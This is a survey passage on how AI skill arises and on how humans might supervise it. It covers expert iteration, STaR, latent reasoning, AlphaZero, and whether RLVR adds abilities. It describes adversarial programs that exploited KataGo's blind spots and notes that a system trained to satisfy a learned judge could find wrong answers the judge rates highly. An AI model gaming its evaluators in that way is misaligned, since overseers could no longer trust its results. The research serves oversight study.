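Here p is the probability the network gives to the move, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, but after 999 tries the bonus is only 0.05. The network therefore determines which moves the search tries first, but the simulated results can outweigh the bonus as the number of tries grows. The guided search won 97% of games against the unguided one. Doubling the number of simulated games without adding a network gave a win rate of only 56%.

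Repeating the cycle improved both the network and the search. Later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training, so the network alone chose better moves than the earlier search had found with 10,000 simulated games.

The final search won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both programs used 10,000 simulated games per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, and its designers had built in much knowledge of the game, whereas expert iteration started from the rules. However, Anthony and colleagues couldn't get the latest versions. On a larger board, MoHex 2.0 is about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0, enough to win roughly four in five games between them.

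Expert iteration and iterated amplification have nearly the same structure:

| Part of the loop | Expert iteration on Hex | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | Apprentice network | Model X |
| Improvement operator | Tree search guided by the network | Person H, helped by several copies of X |
| Standard for a better answer | Who wins under the rules | How H splits questions and combines answers |
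| Training target | How often the search tried each move | The combined answer |
| Discarded after training | The search tree | The subquestions |

Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between expert iteration and iterated amplification is what counts as a better answer. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that someone wins every simulated game of Go, even if both sides play badly, so the search always gets some information from outside the model. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero, which uses the same kind of loop as expert iteration, was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable.

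But most tasks have no simple score, and Christiano did not want one for every task. He thought that letting a well-meaning model think for longer might keep it well-meaning, but that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not. Another commenter thought that making the distillation step safe would be the hardest part of the plan.

### Self-taught reasoning

Language models can run a similar loop on their own written reasoning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, a large set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Each round of STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", has four steps:

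1. The model reasons through each question in writing and gives an answer.
2. A program keeps the attempts that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. The program applies the same filter.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything the program kept, with the hints removed.

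The improvement in STaR comes from the filter, not from a component that looks further ahead than the model does. With filtering, a model that is right 30% of the time can produce a training set in which every final answer is right. Without hints, the loop stops when the model solves no new questions, because a question it always fails contributes no training data.

| Task | GPT-J prompted to reason | GPT-J trained on answers only | STaR with hints |
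|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to five digits | Under 1% on two digits, near zero on more | 76.3% | 89.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, multiple-choice common sense | 36.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was about 30 times larger and fine-tuned on answers. The hints were most useful for addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round. They made little difference on GSM8K. The starting model must already do better than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic.

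STaR makes the model more likely to find a good line of reasoning on its first attempt, without a hint, but it does not shorten the model's answers. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a later version, V-STaR, that also uses the failed solutions and trains a second model as a verifier to judge solutions. V-STaR raised accuracy by 4% to 17% on common tests of code and mathematics.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

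Striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same trick wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. A filter that checks only final answers would keep the first example, and training on it would make the model more likely to use the trick in the next round. The loop corrects the mistake only if the trick fails often enough on other training questions.

A simple formula shows how much flawed reasoning such a filter lets through. Suppose a share s of the model's attempts reason soundly and always reach the right answer, while the rest reach it by luck with probability g:

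flawed share of kept attempts = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right one time in five, so g is 0.2. If half the attempts are sound, about 17% of the kept ones will be flawed. If only a tenth are sound, about 64% of the kept ones will be flawed. The filter is therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, which are also the ones where the model most needs new examples.

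Hints make this worse because they give the model the answer its reasoning should reach. Zelikman and colleagues found that some explanations kept for training amounted to "the question implies the answer", with no reason given. They also tried sampling more varied attempts instead of giving hints. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on addition the written working became meaningless and progress stalled.

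Later models have the same problem. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of attempts that reached the correct answer, across various language models before reinforcement learning. Rewarding these flawed attempts helped the models improve quickly at first but could later trap them in unreliable reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted such errors into six types in a model trained with rewards for its final answers. In a "miracle step", the model reaches a crucial result through a process that human annotators cannot follow.

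A miracle step could be a lucky guess, a memorised answer, or valid reasoning that training has compressed, and a reader cannot easily tell which. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counts a solution as flawed if it leaves out essential steps, even when the answer is right. That rule is sensible for marking proofs, but distillation is designed to produce answers with steps left out.

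### Filters that check the steps

Formal proofs offer a stricter filter, because a program checks every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) traces this approach to GPT-f, a model from 2020 that searched for proofs and then trained on the ones a checker accepted. GPT-f proved about 57% of the theorems in a test from the Metamath library, compared with 21% for the best earlier system. Later researchers added a curriculum, automatically generating problems of intermediate difficulty to help the model work up to harder ones.

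*ProofOptimizer* (2025) applies the loop to shortening proofs. Its model starts with 145,000 proofs and writes four simpler versions of each. The proof checker Lean verifies them, and the shortest valid version becomes a training example if it is at least 20% shorter than the proof it replaces. The next round starts from the simplified proofs. From the second round on, the training data also pairs each original proof with its latest simplification, so the model learns to make a change in one step that had taken several rounds.

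In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the model repeatedly repairs a failed proof until it is correct or the budget runs out. The model is trained on its successful repairs and on the problems it solved on its first attempt. The researchers have to keep collecting new examples, because a model that has learned to fix its old mistakes starts making different ones. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) works backwards from finished solutions to the plans that could have led to them, then trains the model to plan before it solves. As with STaR's hints, knowing the result makes the reasoning easier to construct.

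Even these filters do not check everything the model learns. Lean-STaR, for example, writes an informal thought before each formal step and trains on both if Lean accepts the proof. Lean checks only the formal steps, so a confused thought that precedes a valid step can enter the training data.

### Shorter and silent answers

Models usually answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, but this is slow. According to *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), even multiplying two five-digit numbers takes about seventy intermediate tokens. Researchers have tried to train models to get the same results without writing out the steps.

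In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) distilled several slow prompting methods into a model that answers directly. Its answers were better than the original model's direct answers and took less compute than the slow methods. But The Decoder reported that the training did not work for chain-of-thought reasoning.

A more gradual method has worked better with written steps. To compute 12 × 34, a model might write the partial products 48 and 360 before giving 408. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) first trains the model on all the intermediate steps, then removes them one token at a time as training continues, until the model gives the answer without writing any steps.

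Other methods replace the written steps with a small number of internal ones. *LoRi* (2026) measured answers 5.1 to 6.9 times faster than with written reasoning in models with one to eight billion parameters. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), one earlier method kept 94% of the accuracy of written reasoning at twice the speed, another kept 91% at 3.9 times the speed, and the paper's own method kept 97% at 3.9 times the speed. If written reasoning were right 80% of the time, these three methods would be right about 73% to 78% of the time.

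But average accuracy can hide a loss of reliability. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) trained a model to reason internally, using text with planted cues to the right answer. The model scored nearly 100% when a cue pointed to the right answer, 13% with no cue, and almost zero when the cue pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without cues stayed slightly above 60% throughout. Reliance on the cues rose sharply once training began replacing written steps with internal ones.

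Distillation can also move the reasoning into the answer instead of shortening it. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) measured answers from Qwen3-8B with its separate "thinking" stage turned off. The answers averaged about 3,700 tokens before training, and 16,500 to 18,600 after the model had learned from a teacher that used the thinking stage.

Some models carry out reasoning steps internally. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) used probes to look for intermediate results in models solving arithmetic problems. In a model trained to internalise the steps, these results appeared one after another in successive layers. In a model merely told to answer directly, the final result appeared without the earlier ones having to appear first, and the paper suggests that the model was guessing from experience. A network has a fixed number of layers, which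 limits how many steps it can compute internally. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that internal reasoning suits problems whose parts a model can work on in parallel, while written reasoning suits more complex ones.

Models have slowly become better at reasoning without writing it out. Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, can answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. This time has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study of software tasks with written reasoning found a doubling time of 182 days. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, so models have apparently not compressed most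 of their recent competence into immediate judgement.

### Three rounds with made-up numbers

Suppose a model gets a single basic step right 90% of the time, and a program can check the final answer to a problem of any length. In each round, the model solves longer problems by joining five of its newest steps. It makes eight attempts at each problem and trains on a correct one. Suppose that after this training, it gives the right answer to the longer problems in a single step 90% of the time.

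| Round | Basic steps in each problem | Original model, one attempt | Current model, using five moves | After training, in one move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 59% | 59% | 90% |
| 2 | 25 | 7% | 59% | 90% |
| 3 | 125 | 0.0002% | 59% | 90% |

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.41⁸, or about 99.9%, so the model nearly always finds an example to learn from. The original model would have needed about 520,000 attempts on average to solve one 125-step problem.

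Without the filter, the model would train on answers that are right 59% of the time. If it reproduced them with the same accuracy, it would solve 25-step problems 0.59⁵, or 7%, of the time. That is no better than the original model working through all 25 steps, so the loop would have made the model faster but no more accurate.

The assumption of 90% reliability after training is generous. If training achieved only 50%, five moves in a row would succeed about 3% of the time, and eight attempts would solve 22% of the problems in the next round. The limit on layers would also matter eventually, and a "move" might have to remain a short passage of written reasoning.

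### Where the skill came from

After the third round, the model itself encodes the ability to solve 125-step problems. If later fine-tuning made the model give vague answers instead, the ability would be latent in the sense that weak-to-strong training assumes. A few examples might bring it back, and repeated sampling would turn up complete solutions. A researcher who had only the final model would conclude that the knowledge was already there. That would be true of the final model, but it would not show whether the skill came from pretraining or from composing steps.

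Experiments on a model's internal states do not settle whether its answers come from latent knowledge either. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) changed a single internal state of Llama 3.1 8B just before it answered. Average accuracy across 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning. For each question, they built a separate direction for the change from states recorded during written reasoning, sorted by whether each state led to the correct answer. The gain may therefore reflect work the model had done in writing, along with information from the answer key, rather than latent knowledge. Even if the model already encoded the answers, the experiment would not show how it had learned to.

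With a saved copy of the original model, researchers could measure whether it solved the 125-step problems once in fifty attempts or once in half a million. With a log of how each training example was produced, including the model version, the number of moves and any hints, they could check whether longer solutions were built from moves learned in earlier rounds. If they also had the full reasoning, and not just the final answers, they could estimate how many flawed solutions the filter let through.

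The order in which skills appear is weaker evidence. In STaR without hints, the model generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. This fits the composition account, but longer sums are also harder, so they might come later even if training only brought out an existing skill. With hints, the model learned many lengths at once. A better test would be to repeat the training without three-digit sums and see whether the model still learned to add four-digit numbers.

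## Where does the skill of self-play and search systems come from?

A skill is easier to trace when the model starts with none. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began in 2017 as a neural network with random parameters and trained without any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it beat an earlier program, AlphaGo, by 100 games to 0 (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). That version of AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, the year before.

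In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody could write down successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn from databases of games or from self-play. Skill at Go is therefore a good example of expertise that is hard to break into steps. AlphaGo Zero acquired this skill without any expert demonstrating or approving its moves.

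### Tree search and the training loss

AlphaGo Zero learns by expert iteration, which, as Anthony and colleagues note, DeepMind developed independently. In Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the DeepMind team extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. Its network takes a position s and gives two outputs:

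(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is the predicted result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. At every step along the way, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the search chooses the move with the highest value of:

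Q + k · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. N_total is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and k is a constant.

Suppose k is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried the network's top-rated move 90 times, with a P of 0.6 and a Q of 0.50, so the move scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/91, or about 0.57. Another move has a P of only 0.05, but its Q after four tries is 0.55. It scores 0.55 + 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.65, so the search tries it next. If the search had instead tried only other moves until N_total reached 400, this move's bonus would have doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. In the Hex program, a move's bonus stayed the same while the search tried other moves.

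During training, the search also adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the first move. This gives it a chance of finding a winning sacrifice to which the network gives a very low probability. Without the noise, the search can keep missing such moves throughout training.

Both sides choose their moves this way until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss:

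l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's prediction v with the actual result z. The second compares its move probabilities p with π, the share of search simulations that went to each move. The third penalizes large parameters θ. If 60% of the simulations went to a move that the network had rated at 5%, training pushes the network's probability towards 60%, and the next search considers the move much sooner.

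The rules determine one training target, z, and the search produces the other, π. People wrote both procedures but did not judge any positions.

### What the rules supply

The rules of a board game provide a simulator as well as a training signal. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of which position follows each move, when a game is over and who has won. The program could therefore try a disastrous move without harm, return to the same position and try another, which a doctor learning from patients cannot do.

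Self-play also gives a system an opponent as strong as itself. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn little about which of its moves were better. AlphaZero played against itself, so its games became harder as it improved.

Silver and colleagues did make a few choices that depended on the game, though none contained information about which moves are good. They matched the network's layout to the grid of the board, scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves, and stopped games that went on too long.

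For Go, AlphaZero played 21 million training games in 34 hours. Each result records only which side won, so the results contain at most 21 million bits, or less than three megabytes. The system relied mostly on computation, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. In principle, the rules determine the best move in every position, but calculating all of these moves is infeasible. Self-play finds a good approximation. The skill is therefore implicit in the rules, though neither the network nor its builders had it before training.

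### Learning from people or from self-play

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives this player a rating of about 3,500, compared with over 4,000 for the one trained by self-play. These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

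A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, and a lead of 500 means about 95%. Yet the weaker player's network was better at predicting human moves. Training it to imitate people more accurately would not have closed the gap, because some of the moves it learned from were mistakes.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how AlphaGo first learned from expert games, then improved through self-play, and finally used the self-play games to train a second network to predict the winner. Surprisingly, *Neural Networks for Chess* reports that the network trained only on human moves guided AlphaGo's search better than the one improved by self-play. Human games were apparently still useful for teaching the system which moves to examine.

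AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of DeepMind's paper, reports that after three hours the program greedily captured stones like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its play showed a grasp of influence, territory and which groups of stones could survive. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also play, but it later played a new variation more often.

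In chess, Silver and colleagues likewise found that AlphaZero had discovered all 12 of the openings people played most often in an online database, and had played them frequently during training. It could not have copied them, so at least part of their popularity must come from the game itself rather than human fashion. Where AlphaGo Zero stopped favoring a human sequence, the limitation was more likely in the human convention.

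### The network without its search

A second comparison shows how well the trained network plays with and without search. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, collect the ratings for AlphaGo Zero and leading professionals. The table also includes two versions of AlphaGo from the summary of DeepMind's paper.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
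| AlphaGo in 2015, with search | 3,144 |
| Top human professionals | about 3,600 to 3,800 |
| AlphaGo in 2016, with search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero needed search to beat the best human players, because its network was not superhuman by itself. Against a professional rated 3,700, the program would win only about one game in 40 without search, but would lose only about one in 5,000 with it. These figures are rough, since the professionals' ratings come from a different list and Elo predictions are unreliable over such large gaps.

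But the network had learned its intuition from a great deal of earlier search. The network alone was rated only 89 points below the full AlphaGo program that beat the European champion in 2015 using 176 graphics processors. At those ratings, the network would be expected to win more than a third of its games against that program without looking ahead.

Another Go program, KataGo, shows a similar gap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates KataGo's rating at about 2,738 without search and about 4,500 with 512 simulations per move. The paper considers the network alone comparable to one of Europe's top 100 players.

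Search is also much less effective without good intuition. In 2017, the chess engine Stockfish evaluated 70 million positions per second with formulas that people had designed and tuned. AlphaZero evaluated only 80,000 per second, but it won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the other 72. Its network let it ignore most of the moves that Stockfish spent time on. The two programs also used different kinds of search, so the result does not measure the value of intuition alone.

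Liu and Wang tested the reverse case, in which a network learns from self-play without any search. Their program, QZero, starts from random play and uses the results of its own games to learn to predict how each move will turn out. After five months on seven graphics processors, it reached 5 dan on an online Go server, a rating of about 2,000 to 2,100. It had learned tactics, territory and how to keep groups of stones alive, so a network can acquire an understanding of Go from the results of games alone.

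When Liu and Wang describe QZero as comparable to AlphaGo, they mean AlphaGo's network without search, which was rated about 2,200. QZero is far weaker than the program that beat Lee Sedol. It was still improving when they tested it and had used a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's computing power, so nobody knows whether learning without search would eventually reach superhuman play.

AlphaGo Zero resembles decomposition more than elicitation. It evaluates a position by combining many evaluations of later positions, then trains its network to produce the combined evaluation directly. However, a program splits the problem and combines the results, and a single move can depend on hundreds of evaluations that no person reviews.

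### A perfect judge of games, but not of moves

The rules of Go let a program determine the winner of a finished game without error, however strong the players are, so a weak player can be certain that AlphaGo Zero won. This is why AlphaGo Zero could surpass human level even though no one could supervise it at that level.

The result gives much less information about any particular move. Suppose a player makes a serious mistake on move 50, the opponent misses it, and the player wins on move 220. The training signal is +1 for every position that player faced, including the one just after the mistake. Training corrects this only over many games, as other opponents exploit the same mistake. The search gives more detailed feedback because it rates some moves above others, but those ratings come from the network's evaluations and include no reasons.

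AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, when it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals would have expected a stone nearer the edge, and commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

That estimate came from a network trained on human games, and AlphaGo overrode it using search and an evaluation of who was winning that it had learned from self-play. Move 37 therefore drew on human data as well as on search and self-play, which replaced human data in AlphaGo Zero. Human games do not seem to have been necessary for such moves, since Silver and Hassabis report that AlphaGo Zero's inventions "echoed and surpassed" those AlphaGo had played against Lee.

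AlphaGo's win does not prove that move 37 was good, since Lee might have lost anyway. A supervisor could estimate how much the move helped by having two strong programs play thousands of games from that position, half with the move and half with the usual alternative, and comparing the win rates. The result might hold only for those programs, and it wouldn't explain why the move was better or worse.

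### Can people learn what the programs know?

Researchers have tried to recover this knowledge in several ways. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to detect human chess concepts, such as threats and king safety, from the network's activations, using positions labelled by other software. The probes detected many of the concepts in the trained network, and did so much more accurately than in the network at the start of training.

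AlphaZero had therefore learned to represent concepts that people also use, without anyone teaching it those concepts. But a probe can find only concepts that someone can label, so if AlphaZero beats people partly by using concepts they lack, probing will miss them.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They treated these directions as candidate concepts and kept only those that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves and were uncommon in human games.

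Four grandmasters took part in the final test. Each solved chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and then solved new ones. All four did better afterwards. This is encouraging because nobody had to put the concepts into words. But the trial had only four people and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions in the final round.

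Evidence from Go covers many more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to evaluate 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' moves improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. They also played more moves not found in earlier games, and these new moves tended to be better than the new moves played before AlphaGo.

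The timing fits the idea that people learned from the programs, but this is not experimental evidence, and it doesn't show how much they understood. A professional can memorise an opening that a program recommends and play it well without knowing why it is good.

Even when people do learn from these systems, the learning only partly equips them to supervise. The grandmasters improved at positions chosen to illustrate a concept, which is far less than being able to judge any move AlphaZero might make. The professionals who improved after 2016 still relied on Go programs to identify mistakes.

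### How superhuman programs lose to amateurs' prey

Wang and colleagues found that a Go program can beat every human professional and still make basic mistakes. They trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary learned by the same general method as AlphaZero, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It could also run KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply.

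Wang and colleagues' first adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. This could look like a technicality, so they added a rule that kept KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

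They repeated the training against the protected version, and the second adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often detected its mistake only one move before the capture, although a human player would have seen the danger.

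| Simulations per move by KataGo | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and running 10 million can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helped, but the search used the same network to evaluate positions, and that network misjudged the ring. The drawback of training intuition and search together in a loop is that each can leave the other's blind spots uncorrected.

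The adversary was weak enough at Go to lose to amateurs who would lose to KataGo. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned the trick well enough to use it without a computer. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, including some in which he gave it a nine-stone head start. Other people used the same trick to beat several other leading programs.

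A program trained against itself mainly sees positions that arise from how it and its recent versions play. KataGo presumably saw few of these rings in training, so its game results did little to train it to handle them. Self-play that reached the theoretical ideal, in which no opponent can exploit a player, would not leave this weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to analyse games, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

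In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing power as they had already used. It still captured rings, in a slightly different way, and won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

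The defence made KataGo harder to beat, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make attacks impractical to find. However, the defence mostly taught KataGo to handle the examples it had seen. KataGo's wins showed that it was superhuman only against opponents who played like those it had faced. A supervisor who cannot follow a system's reasoning has to ask which kinds of opponent or question are missing from its record.

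In the same experiment, a program with less than 14% of KataGo's training found a mistake in KataGo's play that people could recognise immediately. Supervisors may therefore find it easier to search for a system's failures than to understand its successes, at least when the rules determine who won.

### Beyond board games

Silver and Hassabis hoped in 2017 that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold later made major progress on proteins, but it learned mainly from structures that scientists had already determined in laboratories. Protein folding has no opponent to play against, and there is no simple rule for checking whether a predicted structure is right.

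In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton argue that measurements from the world can provide the reward that the rules provide in Go. An agent helping someone get fitter could learn from her heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and one teaching Spanish could learn from exam results. The user would choose the general goal and give feedback on whether the agent was serving it, which the agent could use to adjust the measurements it pursued. Such an agent could discover methods that no expert would have recommended, as AlphaGo did.

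Signals such as heart rate are only evidence about health, whereas winning is the whole aim of Go, so an agent might improve the number while making the person worse off. The agent also cannot replay a month of someone's life to see what a different diet would have done, so it has to learn from far fewer attempts or from a simulation that may be wrong. QZero can choose a move without simulating future moves, but it still learned from an unlimited supply of exactly simulated games.

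*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that systems with "well-defined objectives" can surpass people through self-play without imitating them. It cites *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which applied self-play to language models.

In *Absolute Zero*, a single model invents programming problems and tries to solve them. It may have to predict what a program will output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. If the model solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for having invented that problem is:

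reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

A problem gets a reward of 0.75 if the model solves it a quarter of the time, and zero if the model always or never solves it. This keeps the problems hard but possible, as playing an equal opponent does in Go. The trained models improved at programming and mathematics, and did about as well as or better than similar models trained on thousands of problems that people had selected.

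The "zero" in *Absolute Zero* refers only to training problems. Zhao and colleagues started from language models that had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, while AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters. When a model trained on programming puzzles also gets better at mathematics, it may have learned a general skill from the puzzles, or the training may have brought out mathematics it already knew. *Absolute Zero* also compared its models with other models, not with human experts, so it is evidence that self-play can replace some human data, but not that self-play produces superhuman skill in language models.

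The method depends heavily on the starting model. Under the reward formula, if the model never solves a problem, s is 0 and the model gets no reward for inventing the problem or attempting it. A randomly initialised language model would almost never write a valid program, so it would get almost no reward to learn from, whereas in Go even random play produces a winner and therefore a reward.

Most tasks also lack a check as reliable as running code or counting a Go board. Developers can train another model to judge the results, but that model is then a fixed network that a second system is trained to beat, like KataGo in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. KataGo was superhuman, but the second system still found positions that KataGo badly misjudged, and the rules of Go exposed the mistake one move later. A system trained to satisfy a model that judges medical advice or economic policy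 could likewise find wrong answers that the judge rates highly, with no comparable check to expose them.

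## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out those the base model had?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without pretraining, whereas a language model starts RLVR with what it has already learned from text. When the language model's scores then rise, RLVR may have taught it a new ability or only made it use an existing one more often. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which usually happens.

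### How a pass-or-fail reward changes the model

In RLVR, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its "advantage", Aᵢ, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and that of each failure is about −0.4. The formula does not separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt, so training also makes a needless detour in a successful solution more likely.

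If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance that a group of eight contains a success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 1%, that is about 8%. If p is one in a million, the model would need about 125,000 groups of eight, on average, to get one that contains a success.

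A problem that gives no training signal now may give one later, because practice on other problems can raise the model's chance of solving it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found that training small models on school mathematics also improved their performance on harder problems.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Researchers often test for new abilities by comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, before and after training. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time looks incapable of it in an ordinary test. But 256 attempts will include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

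Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the success rate to 90% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, and the trained model solves only one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model during training on competition mathematics.

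| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled accuracy on a single attempt but hardly changed how many problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. After that, accuracy kept rising on the training problems but barely rose on new ones, so much of the later gain was probably specific to those training problems.

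The evidence that training removes abilities is weaker than the evidence that it adds few. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms, and three of the resulting models did slightly better than the base model on new problems when given 256 attempts at each. The largest difference was 0.6 percentage points.

They also compared which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 problems that the trained model solved.

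Yue and colleagues suggest that language leaves too many possible moves for a model to explore without guidance. Pretraining makes sensible attempts likely enough to earn rewards, but attempts that stray far from it mostly fail, so reinforcement learning pushes the model back towards what it already tended to write. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts, so pass@k can rise at large k when training supplies something new.

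### Lucky guesses and unusable abilities

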